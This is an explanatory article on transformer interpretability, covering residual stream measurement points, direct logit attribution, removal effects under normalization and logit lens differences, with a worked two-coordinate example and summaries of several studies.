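# Where to measure in the transformer residual stream when crediting embeddings, attention and MLPs

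## How a decoder-only transformer builds its residual stream

A decoder-only transformer, such as GPT-3, Llama or Gemma, is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Three kinds of component supply the content of a prediction. An embedding turns each piece of text into a vector, attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. They all add their outputs to the residual stream, a running vector kept for each position.

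Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, often want to know which component deserves credit for a behaviour. To find out, they read or change the running vector at some point between the first layer and the last. Their choice of point can change which component gets the credit, and so can the way they scale and compare their measurements, because of how the vector accumulates.

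### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The embedding matrix holds one vector for each entry, and the model looks up the vector for each token in the text. In Llama 2-7B, which has 32 layers, each vector has 4,096 coordinates. The residual stream vector has the same length at every layer, so each layer can add its output to it.

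An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. It turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average a set of value vectors from the same positions. Let x_j be the head's input at position j, and A_ij the weight that position i gives to position j. The head's output at position i is then

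```
W_O · Σ_j A_ij · (W_V · x_j)
```

where W_V and W_O are learned matrices. The output of the whole layer is the sum over its heads, plus a constant bias in some models.

An MLP has no access to other positions. It computes W_2 · σ(W_1 · x + b_1) + b_2 with the same weights at each position, where x is its input at that position and σ is a nonlinear function. If x contains information about other tokens, attention moved it there.

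Both kinds of sublayer take a normalized input. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean before dividing, and adds a learned bias at the end. The model computes the divisor, called the normalization scale, separately for each vector, so it depends on everything in that vector.

After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so researchers often choose that difference as the quantity to explain. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences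 about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a store, John hands over a drink, and the text stops after "to", where "Mary" should follow. Over 100,000 such examples, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by an average of 3.56. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, although its average probability was only 49%. The logit difference compares the two names without measuring how likely a name is to come next.

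### One block and its three named points

A transformer block usually holds one attention layer followed by one MLP. In the arrangement that Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, call the pre-norm standard, the model normalizes the input to each sublayer and leaves the running vector itself alone:

```
mid  = pre + Attn(Norm(pre))
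post = mid + MLP(Norm(mid))
```

The post vector of one block is the pre vector of the next. The three points are commonly called resid_pre, resid_mid and resid_post. TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, uses these names in its documentation page *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, along with attn_out and mlp_out for the outputs of the two sublayers.

Notation varies between papers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) uses x_pre and x_mid but has no separate symbol for the post vector, because that vector is the next block's x_pre. Odonnat and colleagues reserve the term "residual stream" for the output of a block. Differences in numbering also cause mistakes. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) counts layers from zero, so resid_pre at layer 0 is the token embedding alone, and resid_post at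 layer 0 already contains the output of one complete block. In papers that count blocks from one, that resid_post has index 1.

The normalized input to a sublayer differs from both the running vector and the sublayer's output, and it can behave differently in experiments. Odonnat and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a frozen model's internal vectors as input, on eight kinds of vector in each block. They ran more than 144,000 evaluations across vision and language models. For language models, the normalized input to the MLP at 60% of the model's depth worked well as a fixed choice. Searching every layer and every kind of vector improves accuracy over the usual choice, the last block's output, and this fixed choice recovered 86% of that gain on average. Probe accuracy measures how easily a classifier can extract information at a point, not which component put it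 there. Still, "layer 20" doesn't specify precisely enough where a measurement was taken.

### The residual sum

Substituting the block equations into each other, from the last block back to the first, gives the running vector after L blocks as a plain sum:

```
final = embedding + (attn_out_0 + … + attn_out_(L−1)) + (mlp_out_0 + … + mlp_out_(L−1))
```

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, so the sum at each position has 26 terms: a token embedding, a position embedding, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

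Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) made this sum the starting point for interpreting transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, from which each layer "reads" and to which it "writes" by addition. They preferred "residual stream" to the older term "embedding", partly because they believed that the vectors often give space to tokens other than the present one. They trace residual connections to highway networks and LSTMs, and note that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same path structure for attention networks. Their own contribution was to use the structure to reverse engineer models, all of which had at most two layers and no MLPs. The extension of the method to MLPs in large models came later and has weaker support.

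In a pre-norm model, normalization acts inside each sublayer, before the sublayer produces its output, so the outputs still add up exactly. The final normalization is harder to handle because it divides the total by a scale that depends on all the terms together. Elhage and colleagues fold the other parts of LayerNorm into the neighbouring weight matrices and treat the division as a variable reweighting of the terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, follows them and leaves normalization out of the notation. This makes the stream easier to describe, but it leaves out the scale, which several attribution methods must handle. Direct logit attribution, for instance, holds it constant.

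The analyst chooses how finely to divide the sum. TransformerLens can split an attention output into heads and an MLP output into single neurons, with the accumulated biases as a separate term. Such constant terms can have a large effect. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) divided the output vectors of a model that fills in masked words into an input term, an attention term, a feed-forward (MLP) term and an offset from normalization. In tests with the model's own output matrix, removing the offset while keeping the feed-forward term always reduced accuracy sharply. A division into embedding, attention and MLP therefore needs a rule for handling biases and normalization offsets.

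### States and writes

Much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from confusing two kinds of vector in the residual sum, states and writes. A *state* is the value of the residual stream at one point, such as resid_mid in block 10. States are cumulative, so if blocks are counted from zero, this one is the sum of the embedding, 11 attention outputs and 10 MLP outputs. A *write* is the vector that a single component adds, such as attn_out in block 10.

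The state does not show which component supplied which part of it, and many different sets of writes could add up to the same vector. If an experimenter finds the answer to a question in resid_post of block 10, the MLP of block 10 may have just written it, or the embedding may have carried it from the start. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models represent arithmetic, reads the stream after each block and notes that the result is the full state and "not the contribution of one block alone". It also reports that, over the five layers examined, the mean length of the vector grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. A write of fixed length therefore makes up a smaller share of the state at greater depth, and that share shrinks at a different rate in each model.

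Researchers choose between sublayer outputs and residual stream states according to their purpose. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses sublayer outputs, which it compares to tributaries flowing into a river, because the residual stream mixes contributions from every part of the model upstream. *Curved Inference* (2025) argues for using the states because only they show how a token's representation develops over depth. Both positions are reasonable, since the first concerns where content comes from and the second concerns what content is present.

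Subtracting a state from the next one recovers the write between them. In a sequential block, resid_mid minus resid_pre is attn_out, and resid_post minus resid_mid is mlp_out. Subtracting resid_pre from resid_post gives only their sum, so *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) splits each layer's increment into an attention part and an MLP part as its core step. Parallel blocks, where both sublayers take the same state as input, need no middle state. In TransformerLens, accumulated_resid returns states and decompose_resid returns writes.

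A sublayer's write has a single source, but its content also depends on earlier components, because the sublayer computes it from a state that contains what they added. Busigin and Pinter's experiments on Llama 2-7B show how much this matters. They took English words that the tokenizer can represent as one token and forced each into two fragments, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". Some splits succeed, meaning that the state at the last fragment comes to resemble the state for the intact word by layer 30, and others fail. The researchers paired a successful split with a failed one, copied a single write from the successful run into the failed run at the last fragment, and measured how much of the gap between the two runs this closed.

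With the same model and task, copying the attention write of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap when the two words shared their last fragment ("po|or" and "err|or"), but 1% when they shared their first ("fo|lder" and "fo|od"). In the second case, copying the MLP write of layer 1 closed 53%. Because the first fragment was the same in both words, the attention layer's output was almost the same in both runs, so copying it had almost no effect.

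Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention delivers a signal from the first fragment and that the MLP combines this signal with the embedding of the last one. They add that the shared-last-fragment experiment could not by itself establish a separate role for the MLP, because the MLP's input already contained the attention write. The second set of pairs established that role. The MLP's output in layer 1 is a single component's write, but it depends on both the embedding and attention.

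### Where the embedding ends

The embedding seems the easiest term to isolate because it enters first and no other component influences it. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with only an embedding and an unembedding can at best learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". In larger models, the direct path from embedding to output still carries such statistics.

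The limit applies to each position separately. In the sentence about Mary and John, the model predicts the name at the final token, "to", so the embedding term in that position's sum is the embedding of "to". The embedding of "Mary" is in another position's stream and can affect the prediction only through attention, so its contribution is counted under attention writes in the final position's sum. The embedding term can therefore be small even when the identity of the input tokens matters a lot.

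The embedding term also depends on how the model encodes position. In GPT-2 small, the initial state is a token embedding plus a learned position embedding, as Wang and colleagues describe, and an analyst may report the two separately or together. Llama and many other recent models use rotary embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors inside each attention head and add no position vector to the stream. In these models, word order affects the stream only through what attention writes and what later components compute from it. The embedding's share in GPT-2 is therefore a different quantity from its share in Llama.

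Some models also multiply the token vector by a constant before the first block. The original 2017 transformer used the square root of the vector's number of dimensions. In these models, the token's term in the residual sum is the scaled vector, not the one stored in the embedding matrix.

In other models, token embeddings also enter at later layers. The two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, have per-layer embeddings, which supply token information to each layer separately. In E2B these have 2.34 billion parameters, compared with 400 million in the ordinary embedding table. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a related model with bidirectional attention that drops the extra tables and projects the ordinary input embeddings into a separate vector for each layer. In such designs, an analyst who counts only the initial state as "the embedding" will attribute the rest of the token information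 to something else.

The first MLP is the most awkward case because, in GPT-2 small, it appears to do much of what one would expect the embedding to do. Wang and colleagues found that the model could still perform the names task with any single MLP removed, except the first. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in the same model, subtracted the token embedding from the stream just after the first MLP had added its output. Averaged over 3,000 documents, the model's prediction loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. By that point, the MLP's output carried enough of the token's identity for the later layers to work without the original embedding. The paper therefore defined an "effective embedding" as the output of the first MLP with attention switched off, so that it depends only on the current token.

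This vector counts as an MLP write in the residual sum, but in the effective-embedding view it is the embedding, added one step late. Neither label is wrong, but an analyst who credits "the MLPs" with a behaviour in GPT-2 may be crediting a token lookup.

The effective embedding is an approximation, though, and its accuracy varies. The same study restricted the head's input at the tokens it attends to, keeping only the part that lay along the effective embedding. Attention to the important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The median fall was smaller, at 0.06, when the study used a substitute made by running the earlier layers with attention confined to the current token and the start-of-text token. Later layers also help build a token's representation. The approach does not carry over to every model. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*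 (2024) passed token embeddings through the first MLP before analysing the heads of several models, but got better results for Llama-3.1 70B without that step. In Llama 2-7B, the split-word experiments show that an MLP as early as layer 1 already combines the current token with a neighbour.

### A two-coordinate example

Working through a small model by hand lets the reader compare attribution methods on the same numbers. Suppose the model has one block and a residual stream with two coordinates. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model normalizes only once, before the output, and RMSNorm's learned weights are all 1. The first coordinate of the normalized final state is the logit difference between a correct token and an incorrect one.

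At the position of interest, the embedding is (1, 1). Attention adds (2, 0) from another position. The MLP always copies the first coordinate of its input into the second coordinate of its output. Its input here is (3, 1), so it writes (0, 3).

| Point | Write just added | State |
|---|---|---|
| resid_pre | embedding (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| resid_mid | attention (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| resid_post | MLP (0, 3) | (3, 4) |

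The normalization scale of the final state is the root mean square of 3 and 4, which is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.536. Dividing the first coordinate by it gives a logit difference of 3 / 3.536 ≈ 0.849.

The MLP adds nothing to the first coordinate, but the 3 it adds to the second increases the scale that divides the first. That 3 depends on what the embedding and attention had already added. Attribution methods treat these two dependencies differently, and they divide the 0.849 differently among the embedding, attention and the MLP.

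## Direct logit attribution: splitting the final logit among components

Direct logit attribution (DLA) gives each write a share of the model's output score, using only the activations stored from one ordinary run. In the two-coordinate example, it divides the logit difference of 0.849 among the embedding, attention and the MLP. The shares add up to exactly 0.849 because DLA treats the final normalization scale as a constant, even though every write helped to set it.

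### From the residual sum to shares of a logit

The derivation starts at the output. Call the final state r, its normalization scale s, LayerNorm's learned weights and bias γ and β, and a token's unembedding vector u. In a model with LayerNorm, the logit difference between a correct token y and an incorrect token y′ is

```
logit(y) − logit(y′) = (u_y − u_y′) · [ γ ⊙ (r − mean(r)) / s + β ]
```

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

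The analyst can fold everything except the division by s into the token vectors. Multiply u_y − u_y′ by γ coordinate by coordinate, subtract the mean of the result from each of its coordinates, and call the new vector w. The bias contributes a fixed number, b = (u_y − u_y′) · β. The formula becomes

```
logit(y) − logit(y′) = (w · r) / s + b
```

With RMSNorm, w is simply γ ⊙ (u_y − u_y′) and b is zero.

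The next step replaces r with the residual sum:

```
(w · r) / s = (w · embedding) / s + Σ (w · attn_out) / s + Σ (w · mlp_out) / s
```

Each term on the right is the DLA of one write. A positive value means the write raises the logit of y relative to that of y′, and a write perpendicular to w gets zero. All the writes at a position go through the same final normalization, so they share the same s and their values are directly comparable. Elhage and colleagues note that this does not hold for longer paths, which pass through the normalizations of different layers.

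Collecting the sublayers' output biases in a separate term moves credit from "the MLPs" to "constants" without changing the total. The number b comes from the final normalization and belongs to no component, so it must be listed separately for the shares to add up correctly.

In the example, w = (1, 0) and the scale is 3.536. The embedding (1, 1) gets 1 / 3.536 = 0.283, the attention write (2, 0) gets 2 / 3.536 = 0.566, and the MLP write (0, 3) gets zero.

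### Why a difference and not a single logit

DLA also works on one token's logit, but the result is harder to interpret. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a late MLP raises every token's logit by 2, DLA on a single logit credits that MLP with 2, even though the increase has no effect on the prediction.

The logit difference is exactly linear in the normalized state, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity*, so we can divide it among writes. Working directly with probabilities doesn't help because they are not linear in the state.

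The drawback is that everything the two tokens have in common cancels too. In the sentence about Mary and John, a component that raises both names' logits equally gets no credit, even though the model might not have produced a name without it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, consider it valid to study only the choice between the names, as long as researchers say that this leaves part of the behaviour unexplained. Their own definition mean-centres the logits by subtracting their average over the vocabulary, which removes the shared constant but keeps the credit for promoting names in general.

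### Splitting a head by source position

An attention head's write is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its DLA splits in the same way. With the notation used earlier for a head at position i, the share that comes from position j is

```
DLA(head, j) = A_ij · (w · W_O · W_V · x_j) / s
```

Chughtai and colleagues used this split to study factual recall in Pythia-2.8b, with 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They sorted heads by which tokens their contribution to the correct answer came from. In a "subject head", the subject's tokens supply on average more than ten times as much DLA as the tokens that express the relation. In a "relation head" the ratio is reversed, and "mixed heads" fall between the two.

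Subject heads promote facts about the subject whatever the question is, so one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, and depend very little on the subject. The sum of the MLP outputs at the last position behaves much like a relation head. A single DLA value for a mixed head would have hidden that the head combines a contribution from the subject with one from the relation.

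In this finer split, the value for position j shows where the head read, not where the information originated, because an earlier head may have moved it there. Chughtai and colleagues found that information about the subject had spread to the relation's tokens, and they warn that the method could mislead in long texts. They also note that the length of the final state varies slightly between prompts. This changes the divisor, so the same write gets a different DLA.

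Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used the split to find the heads that retrieve a fact from a long context when the answer does not appear there word for word. Earlier methods relied mainly on where a head attends. But a head might attend strongly to "Eiffel Tower" and write nothing relevant to the answer "Yuki", while another attends weakly to the same words and writes in the direction of "Yuki". Gema and colleagues therefore scored each head by its contribution to the answer's logit from the passage with the fact, minus its contribution from an equal length of other text. They left out the division by s, which doesn't affect how heads rank within a single prediction because they all share it. They then tested the results by disabling heads.

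On Qwen3-8B, they disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads by fixing their query vectors at an average value. The overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, measured by ROUGE-L, fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method lowered it only to 0.292. Disabling heads chosen by a version of the new score that used only attention weights lowered it to 0.148, so part of the improvement came from comparing the passage with other text. On Gemma-3-27B, disabling the heads chosen by the attention-only version did more damage than disabling those chosen by the full score.

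Two other results from the same study limit what a high DLA can establish. Some heads contributed strongly to the answer's logit, but mostly from text outside the relevant passage. Disabling these heads did about as little harm as disabling random ones. Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching, which measures the effect of replacing a head's activation. The top tens of the two rankings shared only two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. They conclude that their highest-scoring heads matter as a group, but do not claim that each one is essential.

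### Removing the write

DLA answers a question about bookkeeping: how much of the score does each write make up? A different question is what the score would have been without the write. To answer it, the analyst subtracts the write c from the final state and applies the normalization and unembedding again:

```
direct effect(c) = output(r) − output(r − c)
```

The subtraction takes place after the last layer, so no later component can respond to it. This makes it a direct effect in the usual sense, and Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, treat DLA as an approximation to it. The two differ because taking c out of the state also changes the scale. If s′ is the scale of r − c, and the output is the logit difference, then

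```
direct effect(c) = (w · c) / s + (w · (r − c)) · (1/s − 1/s′)
```

The first term is the DLA of c. The second is the effect of dividing the rest of the state by a different number. Chlenski and colleagues derive the same split for any change to the final state. They call the second term indirect, although it involves no later attention layer or MLP, and point out that it can be nonzero even when the change is perpendicular to the direction being read.

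The MLP in the example is such a case:

| Write | DLA | Effect of the changed scale | Direct effect by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| embedding (1, 1) | 0.283 | −0.219 | 0.064 |
| attention (2, 0) | 0.566 | −0.060 | 0.506 |
| MLP (0, 3) | 0 | −0.493 | −0.493 |

Without the MLP's write, the final state would be (3, 1), with a scale of 2.236 instead of 3.536. The logit difference would be 3 / 2.236 = 1.342. The MLP therefore lowers the logit difference by 0.493, but DLA gives it zero credit. The embedding loses most of its credit when credit is measured by removal, because it lengthens the state almost as much as it helps the correct token.

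The removal effects add up to about 0.08, far short of the output of 0.849. This is not a quirk of the example. When c is small compared with r, and the model uses RMSNorm, the formula simplifies to approximately

```
direct effect(c) ≈ DLA(c) − output · (r · c) / |r|²
```

The fraction at the end is the share of the state's squared length that c accounts for, and these shares add up to one over all the writes. For a model with many small writes, the removal effects therefore add up to roughly zero. This is because shrinking every write by 1% would also shrink the state by 1%, and normalization would undo the change, leaving the output the same. Each removal effect measures what would change if one write alone were removed, and these effects cannot be used to divide the score among the writes.

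Under this approximation, the two measures are close when the correction is small. The correction is proportional to the output under study, so it is small for the difference between two nearly equal logits and can be large for a single logit far from zero. It also depends on the write's direction. A write that points along the existing state can have a large DLA but almost no removal effect, because it lengthens the state without changing its direction.

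### How large the error is in a real model

Baroni and colleagues measured the gap between DLA and the direct effect in GPT-2 small. They computed both for every attention head on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. The average absolute gap was 49% of the average absolute direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

They compared this with two modified versions of the model. In one, they replaced the scale in every LayerNorm with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model along the way so that it could adapt. The error in this version was 0%, as it had to be, because removing a write cannot change a fixed scale and the two formulas become identical. This confirms that the scale was the only source of the gap.

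The other version had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm. Its error was 58%, so fine-tuning alone did not eliminate the error. The increase from the original model's 49% may be due to chance, because the two models' confidence intervals overlap widely.

Another experiment, on GPT-2 Medium, shows components that behave like the MLP in the example. Earlier researchers had identified "confidence neurons" in the last MLP, which have large output weights but change all logits by nearly the same amount. DLA on a logit difference would therefore give them almost no credit. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, one neuron at a time. This raised the prediction loss of the original model but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm. The neurons evidently act through the LayerNorm scale. They lengthen the state, which shrinks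 the differences between logits and makes the model less certain. The version without LayerNorm was also overconfident, but Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the effect of these neurons is only part of the reason.

The 49% figure is not a general error rate for DLA. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from models as large as GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but they measured DLA's error only in the smallest GPT-2, and only for attention heads, not MLPs. They also measured it on the logit of a single token. The correction term grows with the size of the quantity under study, so the error for a logit difference could be quite different. With an average error of this size, DLA could still rank the heads correctly, or it could rank them incorrectly.

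There is no strong reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger models either. With more layers, each write is a smaller part of the final state, but in the approximate formula the DLA and the correction shrink together, so their ratio need not improve. Chlenski and colleagues tested newer models, removing sentences from prompts given to Llama and Qwen, and found that the part of the effect due to RMSNorm's changed scale was small. However, this differs from deleting one write from a finished sum, because the model recomputes every write when a sentence is removed from the prompt, and the new final state may well have a typical length. Anyone who uses DLA on a particular model can measure the gap there with little extra compute, since the removal formula needs no further pass through the layers.

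### Credit goes to the last writer

Even where the scale causes no trouble, DLA describes only the final step of a computation. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, for example, Gao and Gao (2026) gave language models a list of sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. They explained the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other, measured in nats (natural-log units).

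They computed the DLA of every head and MLP and added up the results. The total matched the model's own margin with an average error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. Some discrepancy is unsurprising, because they ran the models in a low-precision number format. For Qwen3-4B, with twelve labelled sentences in the prompt, the main contributions were as follows:

| Writes | Share of the margin | Change when the correct class flips |
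|---|---|---|
| attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| late MLPs | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| whole model | +0.68 | −1.33 |

By this account, the last six attention layers produce nearly the whole answer, but Gao and Gao's interventions point to earlier layers. They replaced the new sentence with one of the opposite class, which also moved the margin by 1.33 nats. Copying only the attention outputs of layers 21–29 from the changed run into the original one reproduced 1.10 nats of that shift. The heads in these middle layers find the matching labels and bring them to the final position, where later heads and MLPs turn much of that information into logits. As Gao and Gao explain, direct accounting credits the last component that wrote each part of the score, while their copying experiments credit its source. Recursive methods try to extend direct accounting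 back to the source.

Gao and Gao also stress that the decomposition is an identity that holds for any weights, including random ones. A match between the sum and the margin therefore confirms that the code is correct but provides no evidence for a theory of how the model works. One of their experiments did test whether the contributions predict what happens when heads are missing. If they do, disabling the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions should lower the margin by between 0.3 and 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16, with a confidence interval from a drop of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. They call this weak support, which seems fair, since the interval includes both the predicted drop and no effect.

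*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in math problems, reports clearer mismatches between a component's DLA and the effect of disabling it. In a Phi model, one attention head had the largest DLA of any component (+2.89 on determinant problems). Disabling it changed the model's preference for the written sign by only 0.46, and that effect vanished when the experiment was repeated. In a Gemma model, some late heads had a direct contribution of zero, yet disabling them shifted the output on one type of problem because later MLPs used what those heads had written.

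The Gemma result is expected, because a direct measure by definition leaves out effects through other components. The Phi result is harder to explain. Possible causes include the change in scale offsetting the lost contribution, or later layers making up for the missing head.

A component's share of the score and its effect in passing on a change can have opposite signs. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) compared each component's share of a logit difference, calculated with the final normalization held fixed, to a derivative that measures how a small upstream change travels through that component. The layer 28 MLP in Qwen2.5 and the layer 13 attention in Llama 3.2 each had opposite signs under the two measures. This can happen because a component can add to an answer's score overall but add less in response to a particular change.

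### Projecting writes onto other directions

The vector w can be any fixed vector, not just a token direction, because its dot product with the state is always the sum of its dot products with the writes. An analyst can therefore take a direction that separates two kinds of input and find which components wrote the difference along it. If the analyst reads the state before normalization, the split is exact because there is no scale to hold constant.

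In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", using Gemma 2-2B-it, a small model that often makes up an answer. Their direction was the average unembedding vector of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus that of confident ones, such as "Paris". At layer 25, the final position's state lay 49.8 units further along this direction for invented entities than for real ones.

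To find which sublayers produced this gap, they subtracted neighbouring states in each layer and projected the differences onto the direction. Over all layers, the MLPs contributed 42.3 units and attention 7.5. Together these account for the whole gap, so the embedding contributed nothing. That makes sense if the prompts for invented and real entities end in the same token, because the final position then starts from the same embedding.

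The exact point of measurement matters here too. Late MLPs each added between 5 and 7 units, but the paper also reports a gap of only about 0.01 at the output of any single MLP. These cannot both be measurements of the same vector. Gemma 2 normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, so the smaller number may refer to the output before normalization. Subtracting neighbouring stream states avoids the ambiguity because the difference is what the model actually added.

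The ratio of more than five to one in favour of the MLPs measures how much each type of component wrote along this direction, and Galeone and colleagues' other experiments show how little it implies about behaviour. When they removed the state's component along this direction, the model's next-token prediction for "Norlandia" hardly changed. On a small set of questions, they also switched off attention in the later layers. Doing so from layer 17 onward did little damage, and the model refused to answer questions about invented entities somewhat more often. Doing so from layer 13 onward reduced the share of correct answers about real entities from 100% to zero. The MLPs therefore needed attention's output from the middle layers, even though attention had supplied only 15% of the signal.

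## Reading predictions before, between and after the sublayers

Direct logit attribution (DLA) divides up the final residual stream, while the logit lens turns the stream at an intermediate point into a prediction, as if the model ended there. An analyst can then credit a sublayer with the change in the prediction between the points just before and just after it. In the two-coordinate example, this gives the MLP −0.493, where DLA gave it zero.

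### The logit lens as an algorithm

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit the method to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous researcher who introduced it in 2020 using GPT-2. It needs no training and only one ordinary run of the model:

1. Store the state h at one position and one point, such as resid_mid in block 10.
2. Apply the final normalization to h. This divides h by its own normalization scale, not by the scale of the final state.
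3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Compute a logit difference, convert the logits to probabilities, or rank the tokens.

Belrose and colleagues compare this with the model's real output, which also includes everything that later layers add:

```
model output = Unembed(Norm(h + all later writes))
logit lens   = Unembed(Norm(h))
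```

A lens reading is therefore the exact output of an altered model in which every later sublayer adds zero. How much we can learn from it about the real model depends on how similar the two models are. In GPT-2, the readings move fairly steadily towards the final prediction as depth increases.

The lens also reads only one position at a time, so an answer can appear in that position's stream much later than the information is first available in the model. In one example, a text explained what people sometimes mean by "plasma", then began a second sentence with similar wording and stopped just before the word. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the top prediction at the final position only in the last few layers, even though it was available at an earlier position all along.

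### Crediting a sublayer with a change in the reading

For a logit difference, the reading of a state h is

```
R(h) = (w · h) / s(h)
```

where w is the same direction as in DLA and s(h) is the scale of h itself. With LayerNorm there is also a constant, which cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. The credit for each sublayer in a block is

```
attention: R(resid_mid) − R(resid_pre)
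MLP:       R(resid_post) − R(resid_mid)
```

The two-coordinate example has these readings:

| Point | State | Scale | Reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resid_pre | (1, 1) | 1.000 | 1.000 | |
| resid_mid | (3, 1) | 2.236 | 1.342 | +0.342 |
| resid_post | (3, 4) | 3.536 | 0.849 | −0.493 |

If the embedding gets the first reading as its credit, the three credits add up to the model's output: 1.000 + 0.342 − 0.493 = 0.849. This works in any model, because each intermediate reading is added once and subtracted once. Lens differences therefore account for the output as completely as DLA does, so we cannot tell which account is better by checking that the credits add up.

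In this block, attention raised the reading by a third, and the MLP then lowered it by more than attention had raised it. Many analysts take only one reading per block, so they would see only the net fall from 1.000 to 0.849 (−0.151) and conclude that the block does little. Taking another reading at resid_mid separates the two effects.

### Why the change differs from DLA

Suppose a sublayer adds the write c to a state h, and the scale changes from s to s′. The change in the reading has the same two parts as the effect of removing a write:

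```
R(h + c) − R(h) = (w · c) / s′ + (w · h) · (1/s′ − 1/s)
```

For attention, the contribution along w is 0.894 and the effect of the changed scale is −0.553. For the MLP, the corresponding values are 0 and −0.493. The MLP writes nothing along w and lowers the reading only by making the state vector longer. A write that shortened the vector could likewise raise the reading without adding anything along w.

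DLA has only the first term, in which it divides by the scale of the final state. Dividing all three states in the example by that scale, 3.536, would give readings of 0.283, 0.849 and 0.849. The changes would then be 0.566 for attention and zero for the MLP, as in DLA, so the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of scale.

This choice affects some layers more than others, because the state usually gets longer with depth. In the Llama model that *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* examined, the mean length grew 8.8-fold over five layers. The first term for a given write would be almost nine times as large at the start of that range as at the end. Lens differences therefore give early writes more credit than late ones that contribute just as much to the final sum.

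Lens differences are more closely related to removal, which subtracts a write from the final state and recomputes the output. For the last sublayer the two calculations are the same, so the MLP gets −0.493 from both. For an earlier sublayer, the lens difference is the effect of removing its write from a model that stops right after that sublayer. Attention gets 0.342 from the lens difference and 0.506 from removal from the final state.

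Lens differences also depend on the order of the writes. Suppose the MLP's write (0, 3) came before attention's write (2, 0). The final state would be the same, but the intermediate state would be (1, 4), with a reading of 0.343. The lens differences would then be −0.657 for the MLP and +0.506 for attention. DLA gives the same shares in either order.

### Probabilities and ranks

Converting the readings to probabilities makes the order of the sublayers matter even when the scale is constant. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, the correct one starts 4 logits behind, and two sublayers each raise its logit by 3. Its probability goes from 1.8% to 26.9% and then to 88.1%. The first sublayer gets credit for 25 percentage points and the second for 61, although both add the same amount to the logit difference, and reversing their order would reverse the credit.

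Ranks have a similar problem. A small rise in a token's logit can move it past thousands of others where many logits lie close together, while even a large rise can't improve the rank of a token already in first place. A token can also gain rank because a sublayer lowers the logits of tokens ranked above it.

### Comparing a state with a state

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used readings at both points in each block to find out why language models count letters badly. They asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to complete prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Yet in most layers, linear probes recovered the count from the state at the end of the word more than 80% of the time.

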